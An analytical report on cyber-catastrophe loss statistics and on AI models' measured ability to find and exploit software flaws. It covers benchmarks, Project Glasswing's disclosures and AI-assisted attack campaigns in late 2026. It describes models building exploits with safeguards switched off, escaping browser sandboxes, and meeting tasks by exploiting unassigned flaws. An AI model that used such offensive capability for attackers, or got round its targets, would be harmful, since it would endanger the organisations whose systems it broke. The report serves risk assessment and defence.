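These six cases are famous, so they are unlikely to be representative. They show that each step can be the obstacle, but the number of rows for each step can't be used to estimate how often that step is the obstacle.

### What past catastrophes cost

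The losses on Johansmeyer's list total about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. A few very large losses raise the mean to $14.8 billion, while the median is about $5 billion. Two worms, SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), account for 41% of the total, and adding the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 brings the share to half. All three spread as email attachments that people opened, so they did not depend on an exploited flaw.

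The years 1998 to 2004 account for 82% of total losses, and losses since then have been much smaller. The seven events since 2009 cost about $24 billion in total, and only WannaCry, NotPetya and MOVEit clearly involved an exploited flaw. Those three account for nearly four fifths of that amount, so exploited flaws make up a larger share of recent losses than of losses over the full record.

Losses may seem to have fallen partly because the early estimates were too high. For SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which make up 57% of the total, Johansmeyer relied on figures from mi2g, a security company that did not explain its method and that critics accused of spreading fear. For the Melissa virus of 1999, he used $1.3 billion and rejected the FBI's figure of $80 million, which would have been too low for the virus to make the list. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly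 cyberattack in history, but the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* put its losses about 30% below those of the average catastrophe. If mi2g's figures are several times too high, the White House could be right.

Johansmeyer argues that even exaggerated loss figures are small compared with the cost of natural disasters, which was $320 billion in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer has a professional interest in the question. Slides for a talk at Columbia University describe Johansmeyer's work in reinsurance broking, some of it on cyber cover, and research on how exaggerated fears of cyber war keep capital out of cyber insurance.

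Losses might stay limited partly because owners can often restore computers without rebuilding anything physical. Johansmeyer contrasts this with a hurricane, which leaves tens of thousands of separate places to repair. Maersk's recovery from NotPetya fits the argument, since the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The argument would apply much less to an attack that destroyed power-station equipment.

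Insurers' scenarios describe far larger losses. In a 2015 Lloyd's scenario, a cyberattack blacks out the north-eastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Fortune (2017) reports that the loss reaches $121.4 billion in a 2017 scenario by Lloyd's and Cyence. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2014) imagined sabotage that destroys businesses' trust in computers. In its extreme versions, the damage nearly matches that of the financial crisis of 2007–2012. The centre had to devise its own method because no comprehensive framework existed. These scenarios help an insurer check whether it could survive a loss of that size, but they don't measure how often one occurs.

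### Fitting a curve to 24 events

To estimate the chance of a loss larger than any on record, statisticians fit a curve to past losses and extend it. A common choice for losses with rare extremes is a power law:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)<sup>α</sup>

Here m is the smallest loss included and α sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. A loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely when α is 1, and about a third as likely when α is 0.5. When α is 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite average loss, which is impossible in a finite economy, so anyone using it has to set a maximum loss.

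The table shows standard fits to Johansmeyer's figures. The last column gives the chance that a catastrophic loss exceeds $200 billion, roughly OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm". The last row uses a lognormal distribution, which assumes the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve.

| Events used | Curve | α | Chance of exceeding $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | Power law from $0.8 billion | 0.50 | 1 in 15 |
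| The 10 above $10 billion | Power law from $10 billion | 1.03 | 1 in 52 |
| The 7 since 2009 | Power law from $0.8 billion | 1.04 | 1 in 300 |
| All 24 | Lognormal | – | 1 in 150 |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of 20, and the difference grows when event frequency is included. At the full list's rate of 24 events in 27 years, the first row implies a loss above $200 billion about every 17 years. At the recent rate of seven events in 16 years, the third row implies one about every 700 years. A 27-year record without such a loss is too short to rule out even the first row's estimate.

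Sampling error adds to this. With only ten events in the second row, the 95% range for α runs from 0.5 to 1.8, which puts the chance anywhere between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 460. That range is valid only if the loss figures are correct, the power law holds far beyond the data, and the events are independent, but WannaCry and NotPetya used the same leaked exploit.

The record is more useful for estimating how often ordinary catastrophic losses occur than for estimating the chance of an extreme one. Three flaw-related catastrophes in 16 years imply a rate of about one every five years, though the 95% range runs from one every 26 years to slightly more than one every two years.

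A change caused by AI would be hard to detect in so few events. If AI doubled the rate of flaw-related catastrophes, the chance of two or more in the next five years would rise from 24% to 56%, so even two would be only weak evidence of an increase. Five years without any would be weak evidence against an increase, since the chance of that would still be 15% at the doubled rate.

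## Controlled tests of AI models that write exploits

Controlled tests can give evidence about AI much sooner than the loss record. Researchers give a model a known flaw on an isolated computer and check whether it can build a working exploit, how long that takes and what it costs. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, and 7% without them. Newer tests use much harder targets, such as browsers and operating system kernels.

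### Anthropic's test on newly fixed flaws

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured how well Anthropic's models could turn a software maker's fix into an exploit. They switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests. Anthropic, which sells security services built on its models, ran and graded the tests itself.

The first part used 18 security fixes to the engine in Mozilla's Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Each model worked on a Linux machine with a command line, a text editor and no internet access. For each fix, it received the changed lines of source code, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for each fix.

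A proof of concept counted if it crashed the old copy but not the new one, which showed that the model had triggered the right flaw. A working exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot normally reach and, again, succeed only on the old copy. Each model had three attempts per flaw at each stage, with a limit of three million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

The second part used 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They were too recent to be in any tested model's training data. All were privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so the models worked from Microsoft's short public notice, the finished program before and after the fix, and an automatic reconstruction of the program's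 code. To grade a submission, the researchers' software rebuilt it and ran it from an ordinary account on a clean machine. A language model then checked for cheating.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox proofs of concept (18 flaws) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows proofs of concept (21 flaws) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows full privilege escalations | 0 | 8 |

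Opus 4.8, the best of the comparison models, came close to Mythos Preview at triggering flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. On Windows it built several parts of an exploit but failed to combine them. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, triggered 13 of the Windows flaws and exploited none. A test that counted only crashes would have missed most of the difference between these models.

On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and its first working exploit in just under an hour. It finished all eight exploits within roughly 12 hours. These are best-case times, because the researchers used the fastest successful attempt on each flaw. On Windows, the first proof of concept took 31 minutes and the slowest full exploit about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost about $2,200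 in total. The eight full exploits, all privilege escalations, cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, roughly 16 times as much as a proof of concept.

Xiao and colleagues also gave three of the models 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept on all 50 attempts for seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Consistency matters to an attacker on a budget because failed attempts also cost money.

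The study concludes that a lone operator with a few thousand dollars and no special expertise can now turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon. That goes somewhat beyond the results, because Mythos Preview took control through only eight of the 21 Windows flaws and worked in a setup that specialists had built. But an attacker needs only one good exploit to take over Windows machines, and eight in a few hours is far more than most criminal groups could have built themselves.

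An earlier Anthropic test on Firefox 147 found a larger gap between models. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. Those figures count successful attempts, and many of the 181 may have used the same few flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model explains that the test supplies crashes in 50 categories and lets the model choose which one to develop into an exploit.

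### Flaws that Microsoft rated as unlikely targets

Microsoft's notices include a forecast of whether anyone will exploit the flaw. For 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, the forecast was "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and for 5 of the other 7. Xiao and colleagues argue that Microsoft has calibrated its forecasts to human researchers and may need to change them.

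The 13 proofs of concept are weak evidence against the ratings, because they only crash the machine and the ratings are about exploitation. Mythos Preview's full privilege escalation with one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely" is better evidence, but it does not prove the rating wrong, since attackers leave most exploitable flaws alone. Organizations may use the ratings to decide which fixes can wait. If exploits become easy to write, attackers will have a reason to look among the flaws that defenders have put off fixing.

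### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two research groups published larger tests in May 2026. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The models received the fix for each flaw and had to get past V8's normal defences. They had up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. A program checked their progress on a 16-step ladder, changing the details between rounds so that a model could not pass by copying a memory address. For each of four models, the table shows the number of flaws on which it reached each level in at least one of three attempts.

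| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox is a barrier meant to stop a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the program. The eight models publicly available at the time almost never got past it. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw, but only when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have helped much, because many of the failed attempts stalled before using all their turns. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the flaws, counting runs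 in which the software prompted it to keep going. Anthropic tested its own models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average. Three runs on each of 41 flaws therefore cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws the model exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, so the model's exploits were already cheap by the standards of this market.

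*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader and, by default, easier, because it switches off the usual defences. It contains 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model receives an input that triggers it and has one two-hour attempt to run code that the system should not allow. University researchers designed the test, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the co-authors, and Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials.

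With the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). The next-best model exploited 54. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 (5% of all the flaws) and GPT-5.5 on 21 (2%). The defences thus stopped most of the exploits, and they also raise the price of a successful one. With them off, GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each, or roughly $260 per success.

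A model's measured success rate depends heavily on which flaws are tested and under what conditions. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench (18 of 41) but only 9% of those in ExploitGym (17 of 185). ExploitBench gave it three attempts and showed it the fix, while ExploitGym gave it less time and withheld the fix. The flaws also differed. According to Epoch AI, those in ExploitBench are known or strongly suspected to be exploitable, whereas ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its own are, even with defences off. An analyst could defend either figure as the probability that a model can exploit a given browser flaw.

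### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to compare models. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit-building. The index has followed a roughly linear upward trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The interval is wide partly because few of the benchmarks were still hard enough to separate the best models. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two other difficult tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which led some observers to conclude that they were equally capable.

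A seven-month lead means that a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have expected this level of skill around November 2026 instead of April. The lead does not show that progress has permanently sped up. Anthropic tracks its models' general abilities with a similar index and concluded in September that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upward once, without making later progress faster. That index covers far more than cybersecurity, so it is only indirect evidence about exploits.

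### The models of autumn 2026

By September 2026, ExploitBench was too easy to show whether a new model was better than GPT-6 Astra. That model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 222 of 410 runs.

These flaws were public, so both companies' new models might have seen discussions of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra ran its own code in 39% of attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits.

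Familiarity with the old flaws may explain part of Astra's drop from 100% to 39%, but the new test is also harder. It requires the exploit to work in official releases of Chrome, and some of the flaws it includes may be impossible to exploit under its rules. The 39% result is the better guide to how Astra would do against a newly fixed browser flaw. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

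On ExploitGym, Astra reached 42.4%, compared with about 30% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1. If only 65% of the flaws are exploitable, Astra exploited about two thirds of the exploitable ones. These scores are not comparable with those from May, because OpenAI removed the time limit. Test conditions can affect scores as much as the model does. According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*, OpenAI reported 26% for GPT-5.5, almost double the 13% that Wang and colleagues found for the same model.

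Astra also improved at working without source code. It solved 88% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a finished program does, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56%.

In tests led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI decided, based on this evidence, that Astra had reached the Critical level, which the company had been unable to rule out in August. These are individual successes, so they don't establish a success rate or typical cost.

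Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, writes that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price per token than for version 5.1. If the model needs no more tokens for the same work, exploits have become cheaper again.

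### Why discovery is harder to measure

Testing whether a model can exploit a known flaw is fairly simple, because a program can check the result. To test whether a model can find flaws, examiners need software whose flaws they already know. If those flaws are public, the model may have read about them. If the examiners use software with no known flaws, they can't tell what share the model missed, and someone has to check every flaw it reports.

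In June 2026, Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, but in its main task the model receives a description of the flaw and only has to trigger it. The best models have also come close to its practical maximum score.

The nearest substitute is an internal Anthropic test based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's system for automatically testing open-source software. The model receives a place to start in one of 228 projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns partial credit for a crash and full credit for taking control of the program. Anthropic reports these results from about 830 starting points:

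| Model | Found at least a crash | Took control of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models were about equally good at finding crashes, but Mythos 5.1 took control four times as often as Opus 5. This suggests that recent progress has been mainly in weaponization, although the crash rate may have stopped rising because there is nothing left to find at the remaining starting points. The 79% figure is also weak evidence about software in general, since Anthropic chose starting points where crashes were already known to be possible. Even Mythos 5.1 gained full control from only about one starting point in 50.

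ExploitGym also provides some unintended evidence about how well models discover flaws. Mythos Preview captured the hidden value by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one on 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 90. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw near the assigned one. If those cases count as successes, the two models' totals are almost the same, at 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5.

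Another of Anthropic's tests has models both find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are small programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and measures the result by the money taken. Cheng and colleagues gave the models 12 contracts that real attackers had stolen from in 2026, without telling them where the flaws were. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The result does not apply to most other software, because smart contracts are much shorter than browsers or operating systems and an attacker who breaks one gets the money at once.

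Counts of flaws that companies find with AI, as in Project Glasswing, don't settle the question either, because they depend heavily on how much the companies spend on searching.

### From test results to real attacks

The vulnerabilities used in these tests differ from the ones attackers mostly exploit. Nearly all are memory flaws in heavily protected software, where building an exploit is hard. Many exploited vulnerabilities are in WordPress and similar systems, and often take little work to exploit. AI can save little time when an exploit is already easy to build, so the tests overstate how much it would speed up typical attacks. The tests are more relevant to cases like BlueKeep, where attackers lacked a reliable exploit.

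The samples are also small. Even if the 21 Windows flaws were a random selection, eight successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 62%. The study does not support applying the observed 38% to the roughly 10,000 flaws from 2025 that had public code but no reliable exploit (which would give 3,800 new exploits), since most of those flaws are in quite different products.

Several tests use one component instead of the full product, which makes an attack look easier than it is. The Firefox exploits ran in a standalone copy of the JavaScript engine. In the real browser, an attacker would still have to escape the sandbox around each page. A Windows kernel exploit can sometimes do that, but the study's Windows exploits started from an ordinary user account, which has more access than a web page. The eight Firefox and eight Windows exploits therefore do not form a complete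 attack. This limit matters less since Astra broke out of a full browser.

Most of the tests ran with safeguards switched off, so they show models doing more than ordinary customers can get them to do. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. Determined attackers try to trick models into helping. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch. Results without safeguards are a better guide to what attackers could do with a stolen model, or with one whose safeguards they can remove. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

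None of the exploit tests includes defenders who notice an attack and respond, or the work an attacker must do after a successful exploit. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as a rate of real attacks, because an attacker must also evade security software and may not know which software version the victim runs. Leaving out these steps distorts estimates of the absolute chance of success more than estimates of the relative change. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of having a working exploit from 10% to 40%, and the remaining steps succeed 20% of the time with or without AI. The chance of a successful attack then rises from 2% to 8%. Someone relying on the test result alone would estimate 40%, which is five times too high, but would correctly estimate a fourfold increase.

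That increase would be larger if AI also helped with the later steps, and there is evidence that it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model at first failed on a second network that imitates industrial equipment, but Epoch AI notes that AISI later recorded three successes in ten attempts there. Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

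Other limits make the tests understate what attackers could do. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after six hours, three times the standard limit. The models had one attempt per flaw and no specialist tools. They also worked alone, whereas a skilled attacker could finish a model's nearly complete exploit by hand.

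## What has happened to flaws that AI found

By July 2026, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 disclosed flaws that people had found with the help of AI. From September, government agencies reported a marked rise in attacks run with AI. These findings are compatible because most of the autumn attacks that investigators have described used known weaknesses and stolen or exposed credentials instead of newly found flaws.

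### Project Glasswing and the rise in serious flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave software companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own code for flaws, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this. Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak, two similar efforts, followed in May.

Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed each month. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Among Anthropic's partners, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, another partner, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

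The rise does not show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models, because spending on searches rose at the same time. If the 21 organizations had spent 3.6 times as many hours searching with their old tools, and had kept finding flaws at the same hourly rate, the May count would have been the same. Part of April's rise also probably came from work that began before the launch, because a flaw found after 7 April had to be confirmed, fixed and published within about three weeks to count towards that month's total.

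Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. This is only modest evidence that older models would have found the same flaws, because recognizing a flaw that somebody has already located is easier than finding it in a large program.

### What happened at curl

Curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software. Its developers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing began. Mythos Preview reported five supposedly confirmed flaws in the code. After hours of checking, curl's developers accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug with no security consequences, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle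 In* (Garrity, 2026). Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that the model found more problems, or subtler ones, than earlier tools had.

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. It could equally mean that curl had few flaws left to find. Either way, a new model seems to add little where people have already searched hard with older ones, but most software has had far less attention than curl.

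A second round of reports went no better. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's developers had rejected 19 of the 34 published by then as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. They had therefore rejected about three quarters of the 25 reports they had assessed.

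In June, Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of their severity. Later evidence is less favourable on both. Besides curl's rejections, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws in one set as high or critical, while the software's developers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

### How many of the flaws attackers used

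For the July analysis, Garrity combined his own list of Anthropic's discoveries with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and compared the combined list with VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws. Of the 1,061 flaws, 14 were in the catalogue, or 1.3% (95% interval roughly 0.8% to 2.2%). The 14 included flaws in Windows, Linux and BeyondTrust's software. VulnCheck's canary machines had recorded attacks on four of them.

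Attackers had exploited one of the 126 CVEs that came from Glasswing. By November, they had exploited two of 442, or 0.45%. Both samples are small, so the true rates could be as high as about 4% and 1.6%, respectively. Neither sample is good evidence that attackers exploit Anthropic's discoveries less often than other flaws.

Garrity compared the 1.3% with VulnCheck's overall figure of 1.4% and concluded that attackers are no more likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws. The comparison is uneven because the 1.4%, which is the KEV-to-CVE ratio, includes older flaws that attackers had only just started to exploit, while most of the AI-found flaws were new. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that none of the big AI search efforts ran for the whole half-year.

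A fairer comparison uses flaws of the same age. In Mosk's data, 0.9% of flaws had evidence of exploitation within 60 days of publication. If the average AI-found flaw had been public for about 60 days, that rate would mean about ten of the 1,061 had been exploited. Chance alone would produce fourteen or more about one time in ten, so the data are consistent with either the usual rate or a somewhat higher one.

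The number will grow over time. In Mosk's data, the share rose to about 1.6% with longer observation. If the AI-found flaws follow the same pattern, the number will rise from 14 to about 25, or 2.3%.

Garrity's count is also incomplete because it could include a flaw only if a public record credited AI with finding it, and software makers rarely publish such credits for flaws they find themselves. New CVEs rose from about 24,000 in the second half of 2025 to about 35,000 in the first half of 2026. If AI found at least half of the additional flaws, it found more than 5,000, and Garrity's 1,061 are at most a fifth of them.

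Many of the flaws missing from Garrity's list are probably in major products. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and that Google staff had reported most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update. Attackers prefer widely used products, so a complete list could have a higher exploitation rate.

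A fix protects only the customers who install it, as WannaCry showed, so The Next Web's argument that attackers never reach a flaw the software's maker finds and fixes holds only for those customers.

The largest gap in the data is flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret. If a defender later notices an attack and reports the flaw, the defender gets the credit in the public record. The 1.3% therefore measures what happens to flaws after defenders publish them, and it would be the same whether attackers had found no flaws with AI or several hundred.

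### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table combines Garrity's September count with the November figures from Poireault and from Cornelißen (2026). In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen checked VulnCheck's reading against Anthropic's dashboard. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program.

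| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed on the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| – reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| – not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| – duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Fixed by maintainers, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while marking only 15 more as fixed, and calls the record a "staggering failure". But the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 in the same period. That count covers every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report, and it includes the 217 fixed findings in the ledger. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck ended its post with an advertisement for its products. Anthropic, for its part, has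 an obvious interest in the higher number.

By the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%, of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to them. More than half of those reports were less than two months old, so this share is also right-censored. But even if all the fixes were for the roughly 2,300 findings reported by early September, maintainers would have fixed only 27% of that group.

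Much of the delay occurs before anyone receives a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once. Its advertised accuracy of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings (17% of the total) that outside security firms checked, and it counts duplicates as correct.

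Checking flaws carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI search project that checked each flaw before reporting it. The project reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source programs, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per program, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so a heavier load per program cannot explain the difference in fix rates. But Cornelißen is describing his own work, and he may have picked programs with responsive maintainers.

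The backlog matters because other people can find the same flaws. Duplicates made up 23% of the ledger in November, and 18 of the findings listed by September had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck attributes the duplicates to outsiders who found the flaws first while Anthropic's findings waited in the queue. Some may instead be repeats from Anthropic's own scans. To the extent that VulnCheck is right, an attacker with a similar model could also find some of the flaws still waiting for review.

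Large software companies fix flaws much faster than volunteers do, and the ledger omits all the fixes that Glasswing's partners make in their own products. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 206 flaws in June and 622 in July. In October it fixed more than 1,400, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credited language models for the volume. Flaws have been found faster than they are fixed mainly where few people are available to check reports and write fixes.

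AI can also write fixes, but they are often poor. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on fixing six serious and complex flaws. A fix counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Their fixes often blocked only some ways of exploiting the flaw, or passed the tests without correcting the underlying mistake. Six difficult flaws are too few to give a general rate, and newer models may do better. An incomplete fix is especially risky when published, because it shows attackers where the flaw is and leaves them a way to exploit it.

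More fixes also mean more work for everyone who has to install them. Johnson (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that a series of US outages in November appeared to come partly from the rush to install fixes for AI-found flaws. An organization that has just had such an outage has a reason to install the next fixes more slowly, which would lengthen the patch gap.

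### The rise in attacks since September

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

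The NCSC attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it plan and carry out an attack step by step. Security testers built them to probe clients' systems with permission, but attackers now run them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC did not publish a count of incidents. The effects it described ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

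The best-known framework is ARTEX. Its developer published it in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August, according to an FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. In some break-ins, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

In one campaign that the FBI describes, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised customers of a ConnectWise backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organizations' accounts. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), summarizing an article in The Hacker News, reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign against more than 200 organizations. People still choose the targets and supervise the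 attacks.

The clearest numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes all unauthorized access, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

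On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been attacking governments, police forces and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. The bureau named no victims and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure.

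These agencies are not selling anything, although public warnings do support their case for better defences. Their evidence is hard to weigh because only the Japanese figures can be compared with an earlier period. Investigators may also be finding more AI-assisted attacks simply because they have started looking for them. A real increase is still the most likely explanation, since agencies in three countries reported a rise within weeks of one another and the Japanese count does not depend on anyone recognizing that AI was involved.

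### How the attackers got in

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. Its examples include a forgotten key (a password that one program uses to log in to another) and an unprotected API (an interface that programs use to exchange data). According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, such a mistake might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find it in minutes. The agency thinks standard security measures would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

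The FBI's account is similar. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) describes attacks that link several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator privileges, and agents that immediately use any new credentials they find. The FBI's earlier alert lists the systems where ARTEX is most effective, such as supplier portals, old services and employee applications, which get less attention than an organization's main products.

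In these accounts, AI mostly helped attackers find and combine weak spots in a particular organization's systems. Attackers can use some of these, such as a forgotten key, without an exploit. This work is different from finding an unknown flaw in a product that thousands of organizations use, or from building a difficult exploit, the skill that ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure.

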